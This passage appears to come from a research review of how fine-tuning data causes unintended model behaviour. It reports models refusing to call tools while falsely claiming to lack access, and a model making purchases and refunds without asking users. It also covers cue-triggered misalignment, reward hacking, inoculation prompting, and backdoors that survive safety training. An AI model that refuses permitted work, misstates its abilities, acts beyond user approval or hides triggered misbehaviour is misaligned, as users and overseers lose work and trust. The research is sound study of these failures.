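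Many models do not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 240 prompts. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became misaligned in both of two training runs. Three others did so in one run. But insecure code may be an unusually weak trigger for smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which bad medical advice made Qwen3-32B misaligned in about 42% of cases, while insecure code never did.

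They also found that misalignment tends to appear after a model has learned most of the narrow task. In five of seven affected runs, they could stop training before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the skill. But they found the safe stopping point by comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code. A team that doesn't know its data is bad would have no reason to make this comparison. And when they tested Qwen3-235B with adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version behaved much like the fully trained one.

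Hidden misalignment of this kind is also common after other remedies. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted bad data with good data, followed it with good data, or changed the prompts in the training examples. They then asked the models the usual questions with and without a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

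| Training | Harmful answers, no cue | Harmful answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes, one question | 0% | 8.7% |

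Training on helpful chats afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. In the fourth row, an educational framing in the question brought the misalignment back, which qualifies the result of the original control experiment. This didn't clearly happen in GPT-4o, where the rate with the framing was only 0.3%.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested, then omits that instruction when the model is in use. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic found it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in RL and adopted it for training Claude. In their own SFT experiments, however, the inoculation prompt and some harmless prompts with similar wording became triggers for misalignment.

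Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. The same prompt then triggered harmful answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if the model had trained on its own wrong answers (on-policy data), and 21.6% if it had trained on Qwen3-32B's. On-policy data did not reduce harmful answers when Qwen3-32B was the student. In another test, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave harmful answers 3.1% of the time after training on a teacher's full reasoning traces and 6.3% after training on the same answers without the traces. The traces often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which may have further inoculated the model.

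Changing what a model believes about the behaviour seems to work less well than inoculation prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that exploiting flaws in a reward is compatible with being aligned. The model stated this belief even in debate, but it still became misaligned after learning to exploit the reward. Inoculation prompts reduced its misalignment to nearly the level of models that had never learned to exploit the reward.

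### Facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning on correct facts can make a model less truthful if the facts are new to it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of unfamiliar facts in question-and-answer training examples. The model learned the unfamiliar examples much more slowly than the familiar ones, and it hallucinated more on other questions roughly in linear relation to how many unfamiliar examples it had learned.

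One common explanation is that such examples teach models to guess. A model that has never heard of a town can lower its loss only by stating a location it has no basis for, and it may learn to do the same with other towns. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models became overconfident about people they knew nothing about as soon as they began to learn facts about the people in their training data. Fine-tuning on new people also quickly damaged what the models knew about earlier ones, and mixing in old facts helped only partly.

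*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) points to interference between similar memories as a main cause of hallucination after fine-tuning. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same kind of fact about places with names like "Loc_fcfb42" caused no such errors, even with many new facts. A general habit of guessing should have caused errors in both cases, so this is fairly strong evidence that interference matters.

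The remedy depends on whether the model needs the new facts. If it only needs to learn the task, freezing some groups of weights lets it do so while protecting what it already knows. Self-distillation, which uses the model's earlier behaviour as a teacher, preserved old facts while the model learned new ones, so it suits models that need both. A team can also test the model on each question before training and leave out the examples it can't answer. This avoids the problem but also removes the knowledge that some teams want external data to supply.

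### Refusals that spread to working tools

Small errors in the form of training data can do as much damage as factual errors. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to use office tools, using 5,976 transcripts from their own simulated office and 15,001 from three public collections. The model's success rate on new office tasks of the same kinds rose from about 53% to 99%, but its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 31.4% on the part of the function-calling benchmark BFCL that the benchmark's authors wrote.

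The model had mostly stopped calling tools. It answered 374 of 400 simple programming requests without a tool call, although the original model had called a tool for every one. In 255 of those answers, it claimed to have no access to the tool it had just received. About 780 of the public transcripts contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and the model had extended them to almost any request for a calculation.

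Kovalenko and Redchych removed 1,751 public transcripts containing refusal templates, about 8% of the mixture. They also limited the number of other examples that began without a tool call and dropped one arithmetic task. Accuracy returned to 84.8%. But the filter also removed legitimate refusals, so the model called tools too readily when no available tool fit the request. It correctly declined 75.0% of such requests, down from 88.8% before any training.

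To fix this, the researchers added 1,500 examples in which a tool matched the topic of a request but couldn't fulfil it, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest. The rate of correct refusals rose to 89.6%. But on an unfamiliar shopping site, this version made 64 purchases, cancellations or refunds without asking the user to confirm, compared with 24 for the version trained on the filtered data and 7 for the original model. Each correction taught the behaviour in its examples but made a related one worse. The study used small models and LoRA, so larger models may be less affected.

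### Models that stop reasoning

A model can also learn from what a dataset leaves out. Most datasets of instructions and answers contain no reasoning traces, and a reasoning model trained on them can learn to omit its own. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four models with seven or eight billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate trace. They then counted how often each model produced a complete, non-empty trace.

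By the end of training, Qwen3-8B and a Nemotron model produced no valid traces on chemistry, while their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. A team that checked only chemistry scores would have considered the training a success. The loss of valid traces also spread to school mathematics, where Qwen3-8B gave a valid trace for 60% of problems. It solved 98% of those problems and 80% overall, which implies that it solved about 53% of the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the problems without valid traces were harder, but the model had evidently kept its ability to reason and was using it less often.

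A dataset without reasoning traces can either omit the tags that surround reasoning or include them with nothing between them. This choice affected how well models preserved their reasoning, and a model's default format was not reliably the safer one. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept valid traces on 71% of chemistry questions when the data had empty tags, and on none when it had no tags. With Qwen3-8B, omitting the tags preserved reasoning better on other tasks.

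Loss masking is an easy remedy. If the data has empty reasoning tags and the mask excludes them, the model isn't directly trained to skip its reasoning. With this mask, the Llama model kept valid traces on 62% of chemistry questions. Adding reasoning traces from GPT-5-mini brought it close to 100% on all three tests. With the same traces, Olmo-3-7B gave valid reasoning on only 22% of school mathematics problems, compared with 45% after ordinary fine-tuning in its default format. Most of its traces stopped before they were complete. Twist and colleagues didn't measure whether the valid traces contributed to the answers, so these results show only how often the models wrote them.

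### Leaked tests, poisoned data and narrowing

Benchmark leakage makes a model look better than it is. If a model can solve half of the problems in a test but has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of the test from its training data, it scores about 55%. Overlap filters can miss reworded questions, and Li and colleagues warn that an agent's search tool can also bring test answers into its transcripts. Questions written after the team collected its data provide a better check than any filter.

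In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds examples that teach a model a harmful behaviour, often one that appears only when a particular cue is present, so that ordinary tests don't reveal it. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that a backdoor of this kind can survive later SFT, RL and adversarial training. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that is likewise triggered by cues, although the cues were innocent and nobody planted the behaviour on purpose. The cue is hard to find in both cases, so it is safer to control who can add data and to check new sources before mixing them in.

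A model's range of outputs can narrow even when the training data contains no bad examples. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained models on the outputs of earlier models over several generations and found that rare content disappeared first, an effect they called model collapse. If 1% of a model's answers use an unusual method and the next model trains on a random sample of 100 answers, there is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include the method. If the new model then never uses it, later models trained on its answers cannot learn the method from them.

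The usual reply is that developers don't train this way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the damage stays bounded if each generation's data is added to the original human data instead of replacing it. In the example, if half of every training set came from the original source, the unusual method could reappear in each new set. Developers also usually restart post-training from a base model trained on human text.

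Verification is only a partial solution. A proof checker can stop false proofs from accumulating over generations, but it can't restore a valid method that no model uses any more. Filters also tend to favour easy problems. Verification therefore protects correctness better than variety, so a team that relies on it still needs new problems and more than one source of solutions.

### What a dataset should record

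Tracing these faults depends on metadata. Li and colleagues want each example to keep its own metadata, including any risks inherited from earlier models, because a description of the whole dataset can't show which examples a faulty teacher model wrote.

| What to record | What it helps to trace |
|---|---|
| Original source, date and later edits | Refusal templates, poisoned examples, leaked tests |
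| Teacher's exact version and base model, and any earlier teachers | Hidden traits, narrowing over generations |
| Full prompt used to generate the text, including parts later removed | Traits from a system prompt, effects of inoculation |
| Chat template, reasoning tags and loss mask | Loss of reasoning traces |
| Each filter, with the number of examples removed from each source | Loss of legitimate refusals or hard problems |
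| Student's success rate on the example before training | Unfamiliar facts |
| Benchmarks checked for overlap, and the method used | Inflated test scores |

Such records are most useful together with tools that link a model's behaviour to its training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one tool to find unexpected behaviours in a finished model and another to trace them to specific training examples. For instance, some models rejected true statements when a question had a particular format. Murray and colleagues found that such failures often came from separate blocks of data in which format and content happened to occur together.

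The harmful examples may be a small part of a bad source. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much each example contributed to emergent misalignment. Training on one 5% subset of the harmful data made a model misaligned in up to 60% of answers, while a different 5% subset made it misaligned in only 20%. Estimates of each example's contribution can be wrong, so a team should retrain without the suspected examples and compare the result with a model trained without the same number of randomly chosen examples.
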